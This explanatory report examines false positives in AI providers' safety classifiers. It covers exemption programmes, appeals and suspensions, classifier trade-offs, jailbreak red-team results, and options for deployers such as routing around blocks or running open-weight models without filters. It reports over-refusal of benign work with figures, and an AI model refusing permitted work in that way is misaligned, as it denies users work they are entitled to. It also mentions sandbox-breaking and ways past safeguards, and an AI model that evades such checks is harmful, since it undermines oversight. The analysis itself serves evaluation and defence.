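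Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default. It exempts some cybersecurity customers on Mythos 5.2 until a replacement system is ready, but describes no similar exemption for life scientists. A drug company that can't let outsiders store its research may therefore have to wait, even if it passes the vetting.

OpenAI also has a limited programme that allows more detailed answers on dual-use subjects for life-sciences research. OpenAI considers each applicant's biosafety, security controls and intended use before granting access, and it still monitors for abuse and blocks help with weapons. Applicants request a form from their account representative, so applying is harder for a researcher who has no representative than for a large drug company.

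### OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity

OpenAI announced its cybersecurity programme in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026). It now calls the programme Daybreak and offers two tiers. Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches, and Red covers authorised attack tests and vulnerability research. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

An approval may loosen the safeguards on only some of a provider's models. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the organisation has Red. Customers with only Blue must choose between the newest models and fewer refusals. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes its most capable model.

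Even on a supported model, the reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to enable them, and then the user or the software has to turn them on for each request. Anthropic's larger customers also have to assign the exemption to particular workspaces or roles. A deployer that still sees blocks after approval should check these settings before concluding that the exemption doesn't work.

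Individual applicants must be at least 18, verify their identity, and have a paid plan and a physical security key. OpenAI does not offer the programme in every region. Like Anthropic, it bars customers from using the exemption in products for other people, though it directs companies that build such products to a separate partner programme. Approved customers must arrange any exemption from data retention separately.

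An approved user can also lose access through no fault of their own. OpenAI removed some individual Blue accounts because of a technical error in its own verification process. It apologised and asked the people affected to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes losing access after more than a month and then failing the new check. Support staff said they could not restore the earlier result. The account is one person's, but it fits OpenAI's stated policy that support staff can't override a verification decision. A security team that depends on an exemption should plan for losing it suddenly.

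### What large customers obtained

Anthropic's biggest customers have negotiated a change that the exemption programmes don't offer. When Fable 5 came out in June, Anthropic required 30-day data retention, arguing that it could detect some misuse only by comparing requests across accounts and over time. Many banks, hospitals and law firms could not accept this, because storing data with another supplier would have required them to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and meet rules on who may read confidential material.

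Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and announced it alongside Fable 5.1 in September. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes months of work by eight members of a group for security chiefs, including those of the largest US banks. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the data for signs of misuse, but they send alerts to the customer, whose staff review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though customers pay for the storage and the reviewers' time.

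Enterprise Frontier Safeguards did not loosen any blocking threshold. Anthropic states that none of the system's options change the model's behaviour, prices or usage limits. During the rollout, eligible customers may use Fable without data retention, but Anthropic says in *Covered Models* that the real-time classifiers still apply to all their traffic. A bank that fully controls its logs can therefore still have a request blocked while debugging.

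The new arrangement is easy to confuse with Fable 5.1's narrower cybersecurity safeguards, which Anthropic announced on the same day. Customers got those safeguards whether or not they had joined the arrangement. Data retention for 30 days also remains the default for customers without an exemption, although the CX Today headline *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* suggests otherwise.

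The negotiations show that large customers can change a provider's policy when enough of them object to the same thing. They may have focused on data retention because it affected every request they sent, while blocks affected only some. A bank's most common tasks also rarely involve viruses or exploits. Customers with the highest false-positive rates, such as virology laboratories and small security firms, probably have less bargaining power because there are fewer of them and they spend less.

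Keeping data away from the provider may also make false positives harder to correct. Anthropic uses stored traffic partly to find its classifiers' mistakes. Under its older zero-data-retention agreements, it keeps the classifiers' results but not the customer's text, except where it needs the text to comply with the law or combat misuse. Without the text, it can count the flags but can't tell which were wrong. A customer that withholds its text will probably have to collect its own examples of wrongful blocks and decide which it can share.

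### Contract terms on false positives

The programme rules, the approval letter and the announcement of Enterprise Frontier Safeguards include no promised maximum false-positive rate, though a private contract might. The published terms mostly protect the provider's discretion. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw an exemption if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI states that no contract or purchase by itself guarantees access to Daybreak.

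If a contract capped false positives at 0.5% of benign requests, the two sides would have to agree on whose rule determines what is benign, who draws the sample and who labels it. In a sample of 2,000 benign requests, 16 flags would be strong evidence of a breach, and could trigger a refund or the right to end the contract early. Without an agreed sample, the provider could answer every complaint by citing its average false-positive rate across all customers.

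The cap would also need a grace period, of perhaps 30 days, for updates that a jailbreak or government pressure makes urgent.

A deployer may find it easier to negotiate commitments that depend only on the provider. The provider could promise to review each reported block within two working days, announce classifier updates in advance unless they are urgent, and run the deployer's test requests through each update before releasing it. These terms would limit how long an unexpected increase in false positives lasts, though not the false-positive rate itself. Large customers could reasonably ask for them when they negotiate data storage.

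### Appeals after a block or suspension

A deployer that thinks a block was wrong can report it. Anthropic reviews specific blocks that approved cybersecurity users report through its form. OpenAI asks for the exact message, the model, the time, the request's ID and a short description of the task that leaves out confidential details. A deployer should log this information for every block, since it is hard to reconstruct later.

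An account suspension does far more damage than a blocked request. On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American payments company. Staff lost access to their conversation histories and the tools they had connected to Claude. According to Mint, the notice cited "a high volume of signals" of policy violations but did not explain what they were. Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained publicly that the only way to appeal was through a Google Form.

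Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after Molina's post spread widely. In an email, it apologised and said it had investigated the appeal. Molina called the suspension a false positive and credited Twitter with getting it reversed. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the appeal would have succeeded as quickly without the publicity. Anthropic did not identify the signals behind the suspension, so it is also unclear whether a safety classifier caused it.

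A false-positive rate for requests doesn't count mistaken suspensions. If 60 people each lose an eight-hour working day to a suspension, it wastes 480 hours, as much as 14,400 ordinary wrongful blocks that waste two minutes each. A provider could therefore have an excellent rate per request and still harm its customers badly through a few mistaken suspensions. Before suspending a whole organisation, a provider should have a person check the evidence, unless waiting would be dangerous. Afterwards, it should tell the customer enough about the suspected violation for them to respond.

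In November, users of OpenAI's Codex complained about being blocked from reverse engineering (taking a program or device apart to learn how it works). People do this to repair discontinued products and remove unwanted features, but attackers also do it to find weaknesses. In IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic AI Tools Restrict Users Trying to Remove Surveillance Ads*, one user reports that OpenAI banned their account under its cyber-abuse rules after they used Codex to examine Samsung televisions. Claude Code users reported similar refusals when they tried to turn compiled software back into readable code.

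An OpenAI engineer, Tarun Gogineni, replied on X that Codex does not prohibit reverse engineering and that nobody should lose an account just for doing it. Gogineni called the blocks largely accidental and said OpenAI was fixing them. If so, OpenAI's rule already allowed the work and its safeguards misapplied it, so the users had no reason to seek an exemption.

Both companies responded after complaints on social media, but these cases are weak evidence of how appeals usually go, because journalists report the complaints that spread widely. A wrongly blocked student with few followers may get no answer. Providers could settle the question by publishing how many appeals they receive, how long they take to decide them and how many they uphold. A deployer could use the share upheld to judge whether an appeal is worth the effort, though it would not be a false-positive rate, since most people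 who are blocked never appeal.

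## Changing the classifier, its rules or the model

A provider can cut false positives by raising the threshold, improving the classifier, or allowing content that it used to prohibit. A deployer can't do any of these to a built-in classifier, but it can switch to another model. All four changes reduce blocks, so a published drop in blocks doesn't by itself show what changed.

| Change | Why legitimate users see fewer blocks | What happens to missed harm |
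|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold | the classifier acts only on higher scores | more harmful requests get through |
| Improve the classifier | its scores separate benign and harmful requests better | it can fall too |
| Allow more content | the provider no longer intends some of the blocks | recall may not change, but the model helps with riskier work |
| Use another model | a different classifier and different rules apply | it depends on the new safeguards and on who the users are |

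### Raising the threshold or improving the classifier

A classifier has one false-positive rate and one recall at each threshold. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold produces the ROC curve. Raising the threshold moves the classifier's operating point along this curve, while improving the classifier raises the curve itself, so recall is higher at a given false-positive rate.

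In an invented example, the scores of benign requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of harmful requests follow one centred on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. An improved classifier raises the centre of the harmful scores to 4.5. The table gives four points on each curve.

| False-positive rate | Recall, old classifier | Recall, improved classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 99% |
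| 0.5% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.1% | 82% | 92% |
| 0.05% | 76% | 89% |

A provider that starts with the old classifier at 0.5% has several options. With a million requests, 100 of them harmful, they compare as follows:

| Option | Wrong blocks | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier at 0.5% | about 5,000 | 8 |
| Old classifier, threshold raised to reach 0.1% | about 1,000 | 18 |
| Improved classifier at 0.1% | about 1,000 | 8 |
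| Improved classifier at 0.2% | about 2,000 | 5 |

Raising the threshold prevents 4,000 wrong blocks but causes 10 more misses. The improved classifier prevents the same 4,000 without adding misses, and at a false-positive rate of 0.2% it reduces both kinds of error.

The provider could also leave the false-positive rate at 0.5% and use the whole improvement to raise recall to 97%. Users would then be wrongly blocked as often as before. Because a better classifier may not reduce wrongful blocks, a deployer should ask whether the provider chose to reduce false positives or false negatives.

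### How Anthropic's 2026 system scores a request

Cunningham and colleagues tried to get a better curve with less computing power. Their exchange classifier evaluated the request and answer together, but it used 50% more computing power than the older pair of classifiers because a larger model processed every answer. The final system keeps the exchange classifier but uses it on only a small part of the traffic.

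A linear probe checks everything first. At each token, it takes the main model's internal activations, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results. The main model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model the paper uses as an example, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

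Checking every token creates many chances for a false alarm. If each token in a 500-token answer had an independent 0.01% chance of a spurious high score, about 5% of harmless answers would contain at least one. The researchers therefore trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens. If 15 tokens score −5 and one jumps to +5, the average is still about −4.4, well on the harmless side. They also penalised confident false alarms heavily in training, because in live use a single flag ends the answer.

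When the probe's score is high enough, which happens for about 5.5% of traffic, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. It then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The scores are log-odds, so 0 means a 50% chance of harm and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Suppose a harmless answer about vaccines gets +3 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, and the system blocks anything above +2. The final score is 0.3, so the answer goes through, although the probe alone would have blocked it. The system would block an answer that gets +2.5 from both.

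Averaging helps only if the two scores make different mistakes. In the bell-curve example, take two classifiers as good as the old one and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The average separates benign from harmful requests by

4 × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

standard deviations instead of 4. If ρ is 0.58, the result is 4.5, which is exactly the improved classifier in the table. If ρ is 0.9, recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% rises only from 82% to 84%.

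Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores on attempted jailbreaks agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. They then replayed about 7,000 saved exchanges from people trying to extract weapons information, with every system set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. The probe combined with the small classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers that needed more compute. The researchers used the same exchanges to choose how to weight the two scores, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

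### What the four designs cost and caught

The paper compares four successive designs. Costs are relative to the older pair of classifiers, and a serious attack is one that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious attacks found | Per 100,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 1.87 | 0.073% |
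| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about an eighth of the computing power of the two-stage version before it. Not all of the earlier savings came from the two-stage design, since newer models and faster software alone cut the computing power used by the second-stage classifier to about a third.

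The final system also has the best robustness result, but a single successful attack is weak evidence. If the system were only as robust as the two-stage version, testers would have found 1.7 serious attacks on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about half the time. The systems also protected different Claude models in the four tests, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments to testers over the course of the tests. The replay of saved attacks is better evidence for the probe, because every system faced the same attacks at the same refusal rate.

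The refusal rate rose from 0.036% with the two-stage version to 0.050% with the final one, or about 140 more refusals per million requests. The paper doesn't explain the increase. The probe may be responsible, since by itself it flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, or the final system may have received different traffic. Either way, each version has its own trade-off between false positives and recall, and Anthropic could probably have brought the final system down to 0.036% by raising its threshold, with some loss of recall.

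A provider can reasonably accept those 140 refusals in return for an eightfold saving, particularly if it uses some of the saving for a stronger second classifier. Otherwise, the chemists and biologists who probably receive many of those refusals get little from the saving. Another remedy, which Cunningham and colleagues suggest for later work, is to write training examples aimed at the exact boundary the classifier should learn.

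### What a change of rule does to the numbers

Allowing more content can sharply reduce the number of blocks even if the classifier gets no better. Suppose a provider's rule prohibits searching for software vulnerabilities, and 3,000 of the million requests it handles break that rule. The classifier blocks 2,700 of these and mistakenly blocks 2,000 benign requests, for a total of 4,700 blocks.

The provider decides to permit the searches. Until it retrains the classifier, this raises the false-positive count, because all 4,700 blocks are false positives under the new rule. Suppose that after retraining, the classifier blocks only 150 of the searches. Total blocks fall from 4,700 to 2,150, a 54% reduction that security teams will welcome. Everyone else still gets the same 2,000 wrong blocks, and the false-positive rate is 0.22%, up from 0.20% under the old rule.

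Recall doesn't measure the harm from the new rule either. It counts only content that the rule prohibits, so an attacker's search that the rule now permits no longer counts as a miss. A provider can truthfully report unchanged recall while its model gives attackers more help. Judging the change requires comparing the value of that help to attackers with what defenders gain.

### The August biology update

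The August 2026 update that cut Fable 5's biology fallbacks by about 85% took several weeks. Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier.

Although the constitution changed, most of the reduction doesn't seem to come from permitting riskier content. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic stopped blocking material such as lab results and symptoms, which it had blocked only as a safety margin. It attributes this to the classifier getting better at telling benign from dual-use biology, and its diagram of the update shows the boundary moving through the margin towards the dual-use material.

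This could be a pure improvement, or it could partly trade more missed harmful requests for fewer false positives. A narrower margin catches fewer disguised requests unless the new scores have improved enough to compensate. In the announcement, Anthropic says only that it verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It gives no recall figures from before or after the update and no success rate for jailbreaks.

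The missing recall figure could change one's view of the update, because "generally trigger" is compatible with both 97% and 90%. Suppose the update prevented 10,000 wrong blocks per million biology requests, and 100 of the million were harmful. If recall fell from 99% to 97%, the provider would miss two more harmful requests, one for every 5,000 wrong blocks prevented. If recall fell to 90%, it would miss nine more, one for about every 1,100 wrong blocks prevented.

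In outside tests by LatchBio in September, Fable 5.1, which has the same biology safeguards, refused nearly every pathogen task, so the retrained classifier evidently still catches undisguised requests. However, the margin exists mainly to stop people who are trying to get past the safeguards, which LatchBio wasn't doing.

In July, Anthropic published how often its new cybersecurity classifier stopped the targeted technique, but not how many more benign requests it flagged. Judging whether an update was worthwhile requires both numbers.

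### The September cybersecurity reduction

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presents the new safeguards partly as a response to customer feedback. Axios described the 60% reduction as a drop in cybersecurity interventions per session for some users.

At least three changes contributed to the 60%, two that reduced blocking and one that increased it. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5.1 permits searching source code for vulnerabilities but still blocks searching compiled programs, which attackers do more often because they usually lack the source. The company also retrained the classifier to interfere less with defensive work. But it chose a wider safety margin because the new model is better at hacking, and the 60% already accounts for the blocks this added back.

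Anthropic hasn't published how much of the reduction came from the new permission, but a deployer can work out what different answers would mean for it. Suppose V of every 100 old interventions were source-code searches, and all of those are now allowed. The number of interventions fell from 100 to 40, so other work went from 100 − V interventions to 40, a reduction of

(60 − V) / (100 − V).

A deployer that never looks for vulnerabilities sees 43% fewer interventions if V is 30, but only 20% fewer if V is 50. V is probably below 60, because Anthropic also found that Fable 5.1 blocked purely defensive work much less than Fable 5 did, and that work was benign under both rules.

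A 60% reduction in interventions can't be subtracted from the launch figure for Fable 5, because that figure counted sessions with at least one trigger. A session that used to trigger five interventions and now triggers two has 60% fewer, but it still counts as a triggered session and the user still gets interrupted.

Anthropic published a recall test for cybersecurity but not for biology. The test used examples from the categories that Anthropic's rule prohibits for the general public, and Fable 5.1's classifiers saturated it, meaning they scored as high as the test can measure. A saturated test can rule out a large fall in recall but not a small one. If a classifier caught every example in a 300-example test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

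Two other tests are more informative. The first measured both kinds of error by checking how often the safeguards blocked vulnerability searches in source code, which are now allowed, and in compiled programs, which are prohibited. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of the allowed searches than Fable 5. Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model, let some of the prohibited ones through. In the second test, an automated attacker had up to 400 attempts at each of a set of concrete goals, and Anthropic ran the set eight times per model. Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks about as well as Fable 5.

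Together, these results make it unlikely that Anthropic achieved the 60% simply by raising the threshold, but they can't measure the harm done by permitted searches. External testers at Trajectory Labs sent Fable 5.1 more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours and never got a complete working exploit from it alone. In four sessions they did get one with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic's policy allows everything Fable 5.1 contributed in those sessions, so none of it would be counted as a miss in a recall test. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results by themselves, in which case allowing those contributions did little harm.

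### What changed with Fable 5.2

Blocks fell again with Fable 5.2, released on 9 November. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on Anthropic's claude.ai, Claude Code and Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%.

The three percentages also indicate what Fable 5.1 had been blocking. If s is the share of its blocks that concerned cybersecurity and the rest concerned biology, then

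s × 60% + (1 − s) × 40% = 55%,

which gives s = 75%. Rounding and any blocks in other categories make this approximate, but cybersecurity probably accounted for most of the interruptions.

A looser rule is a less likely explanation this time, because penetration testing, writing exploits and most biology research are still blocked. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* describes the restrictions as the same ones that Fable 5.1 had. In its example of a past error, the classifier treated a plain request to connect to a cloud server as high-risk activity and sent it to Opus 4.8, although Fable itself had set up the cloud account. Removing such errors requires a better classifier or a higher threshold.

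Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. If so, the classifier must have improved, since a higher threshold alone would have weakened the safeguards. Help Net Security reports Anthropic's statement without a recall figure, so the published reduction is again more precise than the claim about robustness.

If the successive percentages could be combined, Fable 5.2 would block 84% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5 (two cuts of 60%) and 91% fewer biology requests than Fable 5 did at launch (85%, then 40%). Both estimates are rough because the September figure measures interventions per session, the November figure measures blocks, and Anthropic may have used different traffic each time. Users also adapt, so blocks can fall without any change to the classifier, for example if biologists stop asking Fable about biology because it keeps refusing.

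### Switching to a less capable model

A deployer that can't wait for the provider can choose a model with lighter filters. Safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5, the company's less capable model. In September, Anthropic recommended Opus 5, with an exemption, for security work that Fable blocks.

For some of that work, the weaker model does about as well. With safeguards off, the model behind Fable 5.1 found a vulnerability in 78.7% of trials on a set of open-source programs, and Opus 5 found one in 79.4%. The stronger model was far ahead only at turning flaws into exploits, where it reached the top grade on 17 targets and Opus 5 did so on 4. A defender who wants to find and fix flaws therefore loses little by using Opus 5, mostly the ability to write exploits, which Fable's classifiers would have blocked anyway.

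When Fable flags a cybersecurity request, it falls back to Opus 4.8 for the answer. As a result, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on security tests. A deployer that expects a flag would often do better to send the request straight to Opus 5, which is newer and less likely to block it.

For mixed work, whether to switch depends on how often flags occur. Suppose Fable completes 90% of a deployer's tasks when nothing is flagged, the fallback model completes 70% of the flagged ones, and Opus 5 completes 80% with no blocks. If Fable's safeguards flag a share q of tasks, it completes

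90% × (1 − q) + 70% × q

of them, which stays above 80% until half of all tasks are flagged. If the deployer hasn't arranged a fallback and every flagged task fails, the break-even point drops to about 11%. Setting up fallback is therefore the first thing to try, and it takes much less work than changing models.

*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites a footnote in which Anthropic compares Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards. Cybersecurity safeguards lowered Fable's score by 5.1 points on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, though paddo describes the affected tasks as unrelated to cybersecurity. For similar work, a model without such blocks beats Fable only if it scores less than 5.1 points below Mythos. paddo also notes that in some of Anthropic's attack tests, every successful attack was against the fallback model. A false positive can therefore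 leave a user with a model that is less secure as well as less capable.

A model with lighter classifiers may itself refuse more. Anthropic tested its models, with the production classifiers off, on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects in seven languages. With the instructions it uses on claude.ai, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of them, Opus 5 refused 0.47% and Sonnet 5 refused 1.54%. A counselling service that moved from Fable to Sonnet to avoid classifier blocks could get more refusals overall.

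Many deployers can route requests by subject, sending security and biology work to another model and everything else to Fable. The router will make mistakes, but a wrongly routed request still gets an answer from a decent model, so a mistake is much less disruptive than a block.

### Moving to another provider

Wrongful blocks affect which provider people choose. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

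Another provider's classifier will make different mistakes because its rules and training data are different, but the mistakes may be in the same subjects. IBTimes UK, for example, reported blocked reverse engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Before switching, the deployer should replay its fixed set of requests on the new model and compare the quality of the answers as well as the blocks, because a model can have a false-positive rate of zero and still answer badly.

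Instructions and tools written for one model also need retesting on the next, which can take longer than the provider takes to fix the problem. Anthropic announced its two cuts of about 60% in cybersecurity blocks within ten weeks of each other. A company that began a three-month move in September because of those blocks would have finished after most of them had gone. Deployers would therefore do well to try the provider's newest release briefly before committing to a move. Better classifiers will not help with work that the provider blocks on purpose, such as professional virology, for which the deployer needs an exemption or another model.

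### Running an open-weight model

Anybody can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. A deployer that does this runs the model without a provider's classifier, so it sets its own false-positive rate, which is zero if it uses no classifier.

Matt Brown, principal consultant at Brown Fine Security, told IBTimes UK that overly cautious safeguards were a reason to invest in hardware and other models. Brown used the open-weight model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor attached to a propane tank. This is the easiest case for an open-weight model because the user is an expert and owns the device, and the work involves no outside customers, but a local model still needs suitable hardware, technical knowledge and extra configuration.

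A company that offers such a model to the public needs its own classifier. It can write a constitution for its own field and calibrate the threshold on its own traffic, which avoids the mismatch that makes a provider's average misleading. Because it has access to the model's activations, it can also add a probe like Anthropic's, which needs little compute. Customers of a hosted model normally can't do this.

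Catching harm is harder. Training and testing a classifier requires harmful examples, which few deployers have. Ready-made classifiers are available, but in Karne's tests the best of three public ones missed about half of the difficult harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. A single deployer also sees only its own users, whereas a hosting provider can compare accounts to spot someone who spreads a project over many of them.

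Responsibility for misuse therefore moves to the deployer. The deployer's classifier won't stop attackers who have the hardware and skill to download the same model and run it without one. But a public app also reaches people who have neither, and for them the classifier may be the only obstacle. A firm whose twenty engineers test its own products can reasonably run an open-weight model with light filters and good logs. A tutoring company with 20,000 anonymous students would be taking over the misuse prevention its provider had been doing, and it should estimate the cost of doing that properly before deciding that the provider's false positives cost more.
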